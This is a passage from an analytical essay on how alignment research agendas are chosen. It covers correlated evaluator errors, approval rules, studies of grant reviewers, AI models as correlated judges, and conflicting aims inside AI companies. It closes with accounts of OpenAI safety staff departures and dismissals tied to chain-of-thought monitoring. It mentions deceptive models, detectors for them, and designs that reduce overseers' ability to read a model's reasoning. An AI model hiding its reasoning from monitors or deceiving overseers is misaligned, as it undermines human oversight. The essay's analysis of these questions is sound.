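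Venture firms relax the rule for early investments, and this seems to suit alignment research too. V is a ratio, so it rises when failure costs less. A few weeks of pilot work cost little even if the idea is hopeless, so one enthusiastic colleague may be enough to justify them. A $50 million institute needs a much larger success to make up for the risk, which is a reason to ask more people.

Grantmaking outside the companies already resembles this pattern, though nobody designed it that way. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of approving an unusual agenda. If three funders can pay for a small version, the agenda has a 66% chance of getting started. If it then needs $50 million and only Coefficient can pay, it has a 30% chance of getting the money. But the 66% figure assumes that the funders decide independently. If all three ask the same few experts for advice, the agenda's chance of getting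 started may be little more than 30%.

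## Whether the evaluators judge independently

The two mathematicians can apply to at least three funders, but they may have hardly more than one chance of a grant if all three rely on the same experts. Counting the funders or checking who pays the evaluators doesn't show how many chances the mathematicians have, because evaluators can be independent in two different ways.

### Two kinds of independence

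Sah and Stiglitz assumed that evaluators' errors are independent, meaning that one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. This kind of independence describes how evaluators' errors are related, while institutional independence can describe a single evaluator. She has it if the people whose interests a decision affects can't pay her, give her orders or dismiss her.

Suppose the mathematicians apply to two foundations that have no stake in any AI company. The grant officers at both foundations took their doctorates in the same laboratory, where they were taught that mathematical work on agents never leads anywhere. No company can influence either officer, but both will probably refuse the application for the same reason, and if that reason is wrong, they will have made the same mistake.

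Conversely, evaluators inside one company can make independent errors without being institutionally independent. For example, an executive might ask two employees, a former cryptographer and an engineer who trains models, to judge a proposal without conferring. The executive sets both their salaries, but their backgrounds differ so much that their errors are independent on most proposals. If the proposal is for a study that might show the company's main product to be unsafe, however, both have the same reason to find fault with it. Dependence on an employer can therefore correlate people's errors on the proposals that threaten the employer.

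OpenAI has donated to the Alignment Project, but AISI chooses the reviewers. OpenAI can't dismiss them, so they have a good deal of institutional independence from the company. If they share its researchers' assumptions, though, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

If two equally accurate evaluators each approve a good agenda with probability p, and a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, then each verdict has variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two verdicts is the probability that both are yes, minus p². Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance, so both evaluators approve with probability p² + ρp(1 − p).

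Suppose two evaluators each approve an agenda with probability p, and their decisions have correlation ρ. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, passes the agenda with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). A polyarchy, which requires at least one to approve, passes it with probability 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p). The gap between them is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so it shrinks linearly as the correlation rises.

Suppose each of two evaluators approves the good agenda with probability p = 0.7. If their errors are independent, the polyarchy, where one approval is enough, passes the agenda 91% of the time, and the hierarchy, where both must approve, passes it 49% of the time. If their errors have correlation ρ, the results are the same as if the second evaluator copied the first in a fraction ρ of cases and judged independently in the rest. At ρ = 0.5, the figures are 80.5% and 59.5%. At ρ = 1, both are 70%, and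 the number of evaluators makes no difference.

The correlation between evaluators' judgments has to be measured among agendas of the same quality, because two evaluators who are always right agree about everything but share no errors. A funder who sees two evaluators agree can't tell from that alone whether they have both recognized a good agenda or both mistaken a bad one for good.

In the earlier example of 100 agendas, 10 of them good, a correlation of 0.5 moves each two-person structure halfway towards the result of one evaluator alone. If a good agenda is worth twenty failures (V = 20), the polyarchy's net value falls from 136 to 125, while the hierarchy's rises from 90 to 101. The hierarchy was too strict for such valuable agendas, and correlation makes it less strict. The choice of structure therefore matters less when a funder's evaluators are correlated.

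If the correlation is equal for good and bad agendas, it doesn't change which structure is better, and polyarchy is still better when V exceeds 9. But suppose the evaluators tend to miss the same good agendas (ρ = 0.5) while their mistakes about bad ones are unrelated. The disputed proposals then include only half as many good agendas as before, and V must exceed 18 for them to be worth funding. A lone supporter is less likely to have found something valuable, because the evaluators usually either all recognize a good agenda or all miss it.

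### Where shared errors could come from

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between alignment funders' verdicts. Measuring it would require several funders to judge the same proposals and a way to find out later which proposals were good. Public sources document several conditions that could lead funders to make the same errors, but how much effect these conditions have is conjecture.

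Two of the Alignment Project's advisers also have roles elsewhere. Zico Kolter is on the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and Buck Shlegeris is at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Staff also change employers. Jan Leike and Dylan Scandinaro have both moved between OpenAI and Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. People who move take knowledge with them, and probably also opinions about which agendas are hopeless, which could make evaluators' judgments less independent. Their experience could also improve those judgments, since someone who has seen an approach fail from the inside may be the only evaluator who knows why.

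Shared training is plausible because, by the estimate given earlier, only about 600 people do technical AI safety research. Many evaluators must have learned from the same papers and from each other. With so few researchers, several funders probably consult the same advisers too. FAR.AI, for example, considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated. But no public record shows one adviser giving several funders an opinion on the same proposal.

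Evaluators may also hear a colleague's verdict before giving their own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders discuss applications and revise their estimates. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) describes a more formal process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Up to three reviewers first score each application, and between a third and a half of applications go no further. For the rest, the reviewers present their opinions to a committee of some 25 to 50 scientists, who discuss each application and then vote anonymously. Most of the voters have therefore heard two or three verdicts before they vote.

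A hierarchy has this problem built in, because the second evaluator knows that the first said yes. In the example of the 100 agendas, the first evaluator's approval and the second's doubts cancel out, so an agenda she doubts still has odds of 1 to 9 of being good. If a good agenda is worth twenty failures, she should approve it anyway. She would then approve everything that reached her, and the hierarchy would fund 7 good agendas and 27 bad ones, the same as the first evaluator would alone. Her deference is sensible and improves the result here, but it leaves the funder with only one independent judgment from two evaluators.

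A common superior might have a similar effect. OpenAI's alignment and safety systems groups are documented as both reporting to Mia Glaese, but we can only guess whether her staff anticipate her opinions. If they do, asking five of them produces five estimates of her opinion instead of five independent judgments.

### What studies of reviewers show

Medical research provides better evidence, because its funders have let economists study and even redesign their procedures. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, some of whom worked on the disease, and gave each a random batch of 15 proposals to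 score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Scores rose by about one point from the closest pairing of reviewer and proposal to the most distant. The pairings were random, so closeness itself must have caused the difference. The researchers think specialists notice more faults. Self-interest explains the data less well, because a reviewer protecting her position should react most strongly to close work that is also highly novel, and they found no such pattern.

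Novel proposals also scored lower. The researchers measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In a smaller sample of 689 scores, where they could control for the applicants' records, a straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel. That estimate simplifies the pattern, because a little novelty raised scores and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

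Reviewers also disagreed a lot, but averaging their scores removes much of the random part of that disagreement. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers, some of whom scored more harshly, explained 19%. After the researchers adjusted for both, scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7. If the remaining errors are independent, averaging the roughly 14 scores each proposal received cuts this to about 0.45. Averaging would not correct a shared discount for novelty, because if every reviewer takes off two points, the average is also two points too low.

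Evaluators who never meet can still reach correlated verdicts if they are all less likely to approve novel agendas. Suppose half of the good agendas are familiar and half are novel, and each evaluator approves a familiar one with probability 0.9 and a novel one with probability 0.5. Each evaluator still approves 70% of the good agendas overall, but two evaluators both approve 53% of them, rather than the 49% expected if their verdicts were independent. This is a correlation of 0.19.

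This hurts only novel agendas, and the approval rule determines how much. If any one funder can say yes, a second funder raises a novel agenda's chance of approval from 50% to 75%. Adding members to a committee that decides by majority leaves it at 50%. If the discount lowered each evaluator's chance of approving a novel agenda to 40%, a committee of three would approve such agendas only 35% of the time, less often than one evaluator alone. Boudreau and colleagues rightly warn that no amount of averaging can correct the discount. But their reviewers disagreed about novel proposals as much as about others, so some of them could still be funded under a rule that requires only one approval.

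The novel proposals may have deserved their scores. The experiment did not measure the proposals' true quality, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that novel work may have lower prospects on average. Alignment researchers may also be more tolerant of novelty than medical scientists, since nobody has yet established a standard approach to alignment.

Other studies find low agreement among reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which reviewers' scores for a single proposal sometimes varied more than average scores did across proposals, and one study that found agreement on funding "barely beyond chance". Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that Arturo Casadevall and colleagues compared NIH scores with later citations. Within the top 20% of applications, the scores were of very little use in predicting which projects would be cited most, though they did separate the top 20%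 from the bottom half.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what reviewers value, not from error. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving it an overall score. Two reviewers can agree on all three ratings and still give different overall scores because they weigh the ratings differently. In a simplified model of how the conference decides, nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers used the same weights. Papers are easier to judge than proposals because the work already exists.

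Low agreement hurts an applicant with only one funder to ask, but it makes a second funder more valuable. If most of the disagreement near the cut-off is noise, a refusal is weak evidence of what the next funder will decide. The second funder only helps applicants who try again, however. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants later dropped between a third and a half of rejected proposals. If 40% of refused applicants give up, two independent funders who each approve a good agenda with probability 0.7 fund it 83% of the time instead of 91%. A correlation of 0.4 between the funders' decisions would cause the same drop even if every refused applicant tried again.

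### When expertise is worth the correlation

A funder could reduce shared errors by choosing reviewers from distant fields, but those reviewers would know less about the proposals. In her study of the NIH, Li tried to measure both sides of this trade-off. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good researchers get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with quality. She therefore compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

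To judge applications that the NIH had rejected, Li searched for papers by the same applicants on the same subjects. This was possible because researchers often apply for these large grants when the work is almost finished, and publish it even if they are rejected. She counted only papers that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had been a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Related reviewers were therefore biased in favour of their own fields, but they were also better at telling good applications in those fields from bad ones, and this second effect was slightly larger. Treating these applicants as if they had no related reviewers would have lowered the quality of the funded research, measured by citations and publications, by 2% to 3%.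 The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published version. That version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), says in its abstract only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

In the two medical studies, Boudreau's reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, while Li's were kinder to it. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them openly, whereas the reviewers in their study worked alone on anonymous proposals. Alignment funding looks more like the NIH. AISI, for example, judged each applicant's team as well as the idea, so favouritism towards familiar people seems a greater risk than harshness.

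Greater accuracy can also outweigh independence. If three evaluators with independent errors each judge 70% of agendas correctly, a majority of them is right 78.4% of the time, so a single specialist who is right that often does just as well. Two specialists who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, do better than two independent evaluators at 70% under either structure. The specialists' net value is 151 rather than 136 in a polyarchy at V = 20, and 25 rather than 16 in a hierarchy at V = 5.

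Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations favoured having the closest expert evaluate a project when the organisation knew whom to ask, and they may understate the case for doing so. In their model, evaluators' errors are independent and average zero, even among people with identical expertise. Pooling opinions therefore removes more error in the simulations than it would among colleagues who had learned the same mistakes.

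But specialists can be accurate on average and still misjudge novel agendas. Suppose eight of the ten good agendas are familiar and two are novel, and specialists approve the familiar ones with probability 0.95 and the novel ones with probability 0.2. They approve 80% of good agendas overall but turn down four out of five novel ones. If one of the novel agendas would have been worth more than the other nine together, less accurate outsiders might have been the better choice. Li's results can't rule this out because they rely on citations, which favor work that people in an established field already know how to use.

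For most alignment proposals, then, a funder should probably choose evaluators who understand the subject, even though they will make some of the same mistakes as each other. The case for specialists is weaker for the few proposals that reject the specialists' own assumptions. Specialists have mostly dealt with work that accepts those assumptions, so they may judge these proposals no more accurately than anyone else.

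### AI models as evaluators

A fund with 800 applications could use three AI models from three companies for the first screening at little cost. Research on language models suggests that the three opinions would overlap a great deal, even though they would appear to be separate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. A funder who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than one who picks models at random.

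Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants, a task closer to choosing research. Each employer interviewed its top quarter. If twenty employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But twenty employers using language models gave applicants far fewer than twenty real chances, and the same could happen to researchers if several funders screened proposals this way.

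AI models that judge other models' answers can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models because it marks down right answers that it would have got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges and found that all of them favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. The preference remained after they accounted for the judged models' accuracy. If researchers use an AI model to draft proposals, a similar model screening those proposals might therefore favour them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

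Forecasting resembles choosing research even more closely, because the answer isn't known in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The result barely changed when the researchers left out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be less alike.

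Kitch and Shah compared how two models and human reviewers turned ratings of scientific papers into overall scores. GPT-4o weighted the ratings more like the humans did than Meta's Llama 3.1 did. That makes GPT-4o a better substitute for a human reviewer, but not necessarily a better addition to a human panel, because human reviewers are also fallible and a model that closely imitates them may repeat their mistakes.

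Correlation between evaluators can change how many approvals a funder should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Each evaluator forms an impression of a proposal that is partly shared with the others and partly private, and approves if the impression is good enough. The correlation in this model is the proportion of the variation in impressions that comes from the shared part. This correlation between impressions is larger than the correlation between yes-or-no verdicts used earlier. For evaluators who approve 70% of good agendas, a correlation of 0.6 between impressions means about 0.39 between verdicts.

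A large enough committee could screen almost perfectly if its members judged independently, but not if they share impressions. If their impressions have a correlation of 0.6 and each evaluator is right 70% of the time, even an unlimited number of evaluators would be wrong about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% for a single evaluator.

The table applies their model to the 100 agendas with three evaluators and gives the net value under each rule. The correlation between the evaluators' impressions is 0.6 for both good and bad agendas.

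| Approvals needed from three | V = 20, independent | V = 20, correlated | V = 5, independent | V = 5, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 135 | 131 | −10 | −1 |
| Two | 137 | 120 | 20 | 11 |
| Three | 66 | 89 | 15 | 14 |

When the evaluators' errors are correlated, requiring two approvals is no longer best at either value of V. The funder should require one approval at V = 20, which means supporting every agenda with a split vote, and three at V = 5, which means supporting none of them. A split vote is weaker evidence when the evaluators share impressions. The odds that an agenda is good start at 1 to 9. Two yeses and a no raise them to only about 1 to 6, compared with 1 to 3.9 if the errors were independent. One yes and two noes lower them to about 1 to 13, compared with 1 to 21. The decision on a disputed agenda therefore depends more on how valuable a success would be.

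Li and Hai tested their model on 174,384 verdicts by 28 language models. The language models checked factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When the researchers asked one model the same question several times, its impressions were almost perfectly correlated, so taking the majority verdict of three runs was hardly better than using one. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

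The researchers estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and used them to choose approval rules for the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.3 (lower is better). Setting the required number of approvals by how serious each kind of error is, while assuming independence, lowered the loss to 52.5. Taking the correlations into account as well lowered it to 50.8. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the seriousness of the errors. The correlations changed the recommended rule in about 41% of cases but usually made only a modest difference to the result.

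In this model, unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. If evaluators share more of their errors on bad proposals than on good ones, they will all approve a few bad proposals, while at least one evaluator will usually reject a good one. In a large committee, approval with a few dissenters could then be better evidence of quality than unanimous approval. For example, evaluators might unanimously approve an alignment proposal based on a fashionable but mistaken assumption.

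None of the four tasks resembles choosing research. Every item had a known answer, and many of the faults were planted errors in the mathematics or code. Alignment funders rarely learn which agendas were good, which they would need to know to estimate the correlations in Li and Hai's model. A funder could measure how often its AI reviewers agree, but agreement alone would not show how many errors they share.

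## When the people deciding want different things

The evaluators in Sah and Stiglitz's model share an objective, whether or not their errors are correlated. Two evaluators with different objectives can agree about every fact in a proposal and still vote differently.

Suppose the researcher's detector works and would expose a deceptive model a week before its release. The head of safety would call that a success, but the executive who has promised customers the model by June would lose a quarter's sales. Because the agenda helps one of them and hurts the other, nobody can call either vote a mistake without first saying whom the agenda is meant to benefit.

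### The same agendas, valued twice

In the example of the 100 agendas, suppose V (the value of a success relative to the cost of a failure) is 5 for the company but 20 when the gains to everyone else are included, because most of the people a safer model protects are not the company's customers. Suppose also that the evaluators are honest and agree about which agendas are good.

At V = 5, the two-step hierarchy is worth 16.4 to the company and the two-member polyarchy slightly less than zero, so the company chooses the hierarchy. But the hierarchy is worth 89.9 to everyone combined and the polyarchy 136.1, so this choice gives up about a third of the total value.

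Different objectives also make a split vote harder to interpret. It may mean only that one evaluator's department would bear the cost, whereas a split between evaluators with the same objective means that the evidence is mixed. A funder could show both evaluators the same evidence and let them discuss it. If they still disagree, they probably have different aims or different beliefs about how hard alignment is, and another pilot study is unlikely to resolve either difference.

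### Bargains and authority

The organisation theorist James March dropped the assumption of a shared objective in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962). He treated a firm as a coalition of people with conflicting demands and its executives as brokers among them. In his account, the firm's goals result from bargaining among its members, and they change when some members become stronger or others leave.

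Richard Cyert and March explained in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) how such a firm can function although its members never fully reconcile their goals. Departments pursue their own goals. The firm accepts decisions that are good enough for each important member, even if they are best for none, and it attends to conflicting goals at different times. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called slack, also reduce conflict. A company with plenty of chips can fund both a product team and a theory group that thinks the product is a mistake. When chips run short, it has to choose, so funding in a good year is weak evidence that the leadership values the theory.

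OpenAI may have been attending to different goals in turn. Aleksander Madry left in May 2026 because he thought the most important task was to make AI more useful to people. Infobae reports that when he returned in October, he wrote that safety had to become a central priority. But outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a change of mind after new evidence, and plenty had emerged over the summer.

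Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with the formal right to choose a project may know too little to choose well. If a better-informed researcher recommends one, and the manager's and researcher's interests are close enough, the manager will accept the recommendation, which gives the researcher real authority.

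Suppose the researcher always knows which project she prefers, and her manager has time to study half of her recommendations. The researcher effectively decides the other half. If a product launch leaves the manager time to study only one in five, the researcher decides 80%. Close supervision also has a drawback in this model, because a researcher who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects.

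The result depends on the manager approving recommendations without studying them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. That is plausible when a theorist needs only her own time. But when an interpretability researcher needs scarce chips, an overworked manager may leave the project in the queue, in which case overwork reduces that researcher's freedom even though it increases the theorist's.

### Aims that can conflict

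People in an AI company can want at least six things from alignment research. For each aim, the table gives one agenda that people with that aim would favour and one that they would underfund. These are inferences from what the agendas cost and produce, since no company has published such a list.

| What the evaluator wants | Agenda favoured | Agenda starved |
|---|---|---|
| To meet a release date | Quick tests of a finished model | A year-long study of how deception develops during training |
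| Revenue | Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably | Research that could rule out a cheaper but more opaque design |
| A good reputation | A safeguard that the company can announce | Attempts to show that its current product deceives users |
| To avoid a catastrophe | Safeguards that hold even if a model tries to sabotage them | Work on minor everyday errors |
| Publications | Experiments on public models that yield a paper within months | Monitoring tools that depend on company secrets |
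| The success of a favourite method | The next version of that method | A simple rival that might make it unnecessary |

One person can have several of these aims. A head of interpretability may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also be attached to the method she is known for. Her attachment needn't be selfish, because people often choose a method after concluding it is the best, but it still makes her a poor judge of a simple alternative.

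Many proposals serve several aims at once. A better way to stop a model from inventing facts would please both the sales staff and the safety team, and it could also be published. The approval rule matters most for agendas that serve one aim at the expense of another.

### Private vetoes and private favourites

Suppose a good agenda would delay a product, and the evaluator responsible for that product approves the agenda with probability 0.2 instead of the usual 0.7. The other evaluator's probability is still 0.7. In a hierarchy, both must approve, so the agenda passes with probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. In a polyarchy, it fails only if both refuse, so it passes with probability 1 − (0.3 × 0.8), or 76%.

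Private interests can also help a weak agenda. If each of two evaluators would normally approve the agenda with probability 0.3, but one of them invented the method and approves with probability 0.8, the agenda passes 24% of the time in a hierarchy, where both must approve, and 86% of the time in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

| Rule | Good agenda, no private interest | Good agenda, one evaluator would lose by it | Weak agenda, no private interest | Weak agenda, one evaluator's favourite |
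|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of two | 49% | 14% | 9% | 24% |
| Committee, two of three | 78% | 57% | 22% | 43% |
| Polyarchy of two | 91% | 76% | 51% | 86% |

A polyarchy is less affected than a hierarchy by private vetoes but more affected by private favourites. The good agenda loses 35 percentage points to the private veto in a hierarchy and 15 in a polyarchy. The private favourite gains 15 points in a hierarchy and 35 in a polyarchy. In a committee, the loss and the gain are each about 21 points.

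Private interests change which rule is best overall only when they are common. In the original example, polyarchy was better than hierarchy when V exceeded 9. If one evaluator would lose from three of the ten good agendas, that threshold falls to about 7.9. If instead one evaluator favours nine of the 90 bad agendas, the threshold rises to about 9.4.

The protection also depends on at least one evaluator not sharing the interest. If both evaluators are responsible for the product and each approves the costly agenda with probability 0.2, it passes a polyarchy only 36% of the time. Six senior scientists who can each start a project offer little protection if all six would lose their bonuses over a delayed release. An outside funder could offer more if the agenda doesn't need the company's models.

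### Saying what helps

So far the evaluators have voted according to their interests but haven't misreported anything. They may also give scores that don't match their real opinions. Suppose three evaluators rate proposals from 1 to 10, and a proposal needs an average of at least 6 to pass. Two give the detector 7. The third thinks it deserves 5, which would give it an average of 6.3, but he wants to protect his release date. He scores it 3 instead, which lowers the average to 5.7, and the proposal fails.

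His colleagues may learn to expect this and raise their own scores to 8, which restores the average to 6.3. A newcomer can then learn very little from the scores about what anyone thinks. A yes-or-no vote limits exaggeration, since a strong no counts the same as a mild one, but it also discards honest information about how good a proposal is.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure discourages recommenders from exaggerating, because overstating the value of a favourite uses up money they could have directed elsewhere. But a recommender may be tempted to understate her interest in a theory group if she expects another recommender to fund it, so that she can save her share for something else.

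Researchers also choose which benefits of their work to report. The researcher's colleagues told her to describe the detector as a defence against deceptive models, but they could equally have suggested describing it as a way to make the product more reliable, and both descriptions may be true. But if every applicant claims to help the product, a manager can no longer use that claim to choose between them.

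In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser with a stake in the decision can credibly communicate. Suppose a project deserves some share of the available chips, and the manager considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Only the researcher knows the right share, and she always wants 10 percentage points more. The manager can't rely on an exact figure from her, knowing that she would inflate it. She can credibly say only whether the project deserves less or more than 30%. The manager then gives it the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. A researcher whose project deserves exactly 30% wants 40%, which is halfway between those two amounts, so she gains nothing by lying. If she wanted 25 points or more above the right share, nothing she said would be credible.

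The model assumes that people can say anything without penalty and that nobody can check what they say. A pilot result that others can reproduce is far more persuasive than such talk. This favours agendas that produce such results early, while theorists have to rely more on the manager's trust.

### Leike and Schulman in 2024

The best-known complaint by a head of alignment research about a company's priorities came from Jan Leike when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his claim that OpenAI had come to put products ahead of safety culture. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power.

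This is direct testimony that Leike and OpenAI's leaders no longer shared an objective. Leike led the agenda and knew what had been requested for it. But he was also its advocate, and most heads of research think they need more chips. He didn't say publicly which requests OpenAI refused or which projects got the chips instead. Lawfare's commentary concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, which goes further than his statement supports. OpenAI's leaders could have feared a catastrophe as much as he did but preferred a different way of preventing it.

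John Schulman, another senior researcher, gave a different account. OpenAI had put him in charge of its safety work after Leike's team dissolved, and in August 2024 he left for Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, he said he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders were very keen to invest in it.

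Both men may have been right. Schulman had helped lead the team that refines language models after their initial training, and that kind of alignment work directly improves the product. Leike's team was preparing for systems much more capable than any on sale. A company could support the first kind of work generously and the second grudgingly, as March's account predicts. Schulman may also have been polite about an employer he was leaving on good terms.

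Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI had a financial reason to stay silent. The company's exit papers included a promise not to disparage it, and staff feared losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI withdrew the clause that month and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. The company said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. Even so, the lack of complaints from people who left earlier is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

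### Robinson and the pace of launches

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

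He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear, which he argued "guarantees periodic failures". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. Asianet Newsable reports that he wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of protection used in nuclear power stations and busy airports. He also called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, which would need alignment research agendas that run longer than the gap between two launches.

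Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that, in explaining why he left, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but that the pace made this next to impossible. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, citing Business Insider, adds that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for larger changes. If the same is true of the research teams, release dates could prevent long research projects without anyone rejecting them, because the people who would have proposed them never have time. This would be the opposite of Aghion and Tirole's model, where a busy manager leaves researchers more freedom, because researchers at OpenAI may be as busy as their managers.

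Robinson saw launches closely in his job, but he had no known role in dividing staff among alignment agendas, and the published accounts of his essay mention no proposal that OpenAI turned down. After years of writing launch reports, he may also overestimate how much launches dominate everyone else's work. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, which shows that he wanted to be heard but doesn't affect whether he was right.

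OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training while it strengthened safeguards, so the release date doesn't always take priority. But these pauses followed failures everyone could see, while researchers with a long-term agenda have to compete for staff before anything has gone wrong.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The case is relevant because all three supported an alignment agenda that had recently become expensive for the company.

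The agenda concerns a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to reason before it answers. People can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading this text. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and researchers from several leading companies.

At first the companies didn't have to give up anything for the safety benefit. OpenAI introduced models that reason in writing because they were better at mathematics and programming. Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, called being able to see the models' reasoning a "happy coincidence" in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

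A later design change, recurrent depth, made the two aims conflict. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, explains how it works. An ordinary language model passes information forward through its layers and then writes a token (a word or part of one). In a model with recurrent depth, some information goes back through earlier layers first, so the model does more of its thinking before it writes anything. Ideally, a model with 100 layers used twice reasons nearly as well as one with 200, but needs less memory and costs less to run. But people also have less reasoning to read. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on its Astra model that people's ability to monitor the model's chain of thought has fallen substantially. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, replied to critics that the number of steps in Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

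OpenAI gives up little by doing research that measures this loss, and it has published a good deal of it. It would give up much more by agreeing to avoid opaque designs, especially if competitors didn't join. In August, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI drafted a proposal for such an agreement among companies. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

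On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported on Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out that the article undermined their own work towards an agreement.

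OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and it denies that the firings were linked to safety concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports the company's claim of a "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI has not published details of the alleged misconduct. Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

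Wang says OpenAI gave her one reason for her dismissal, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for the dismissal unclear.

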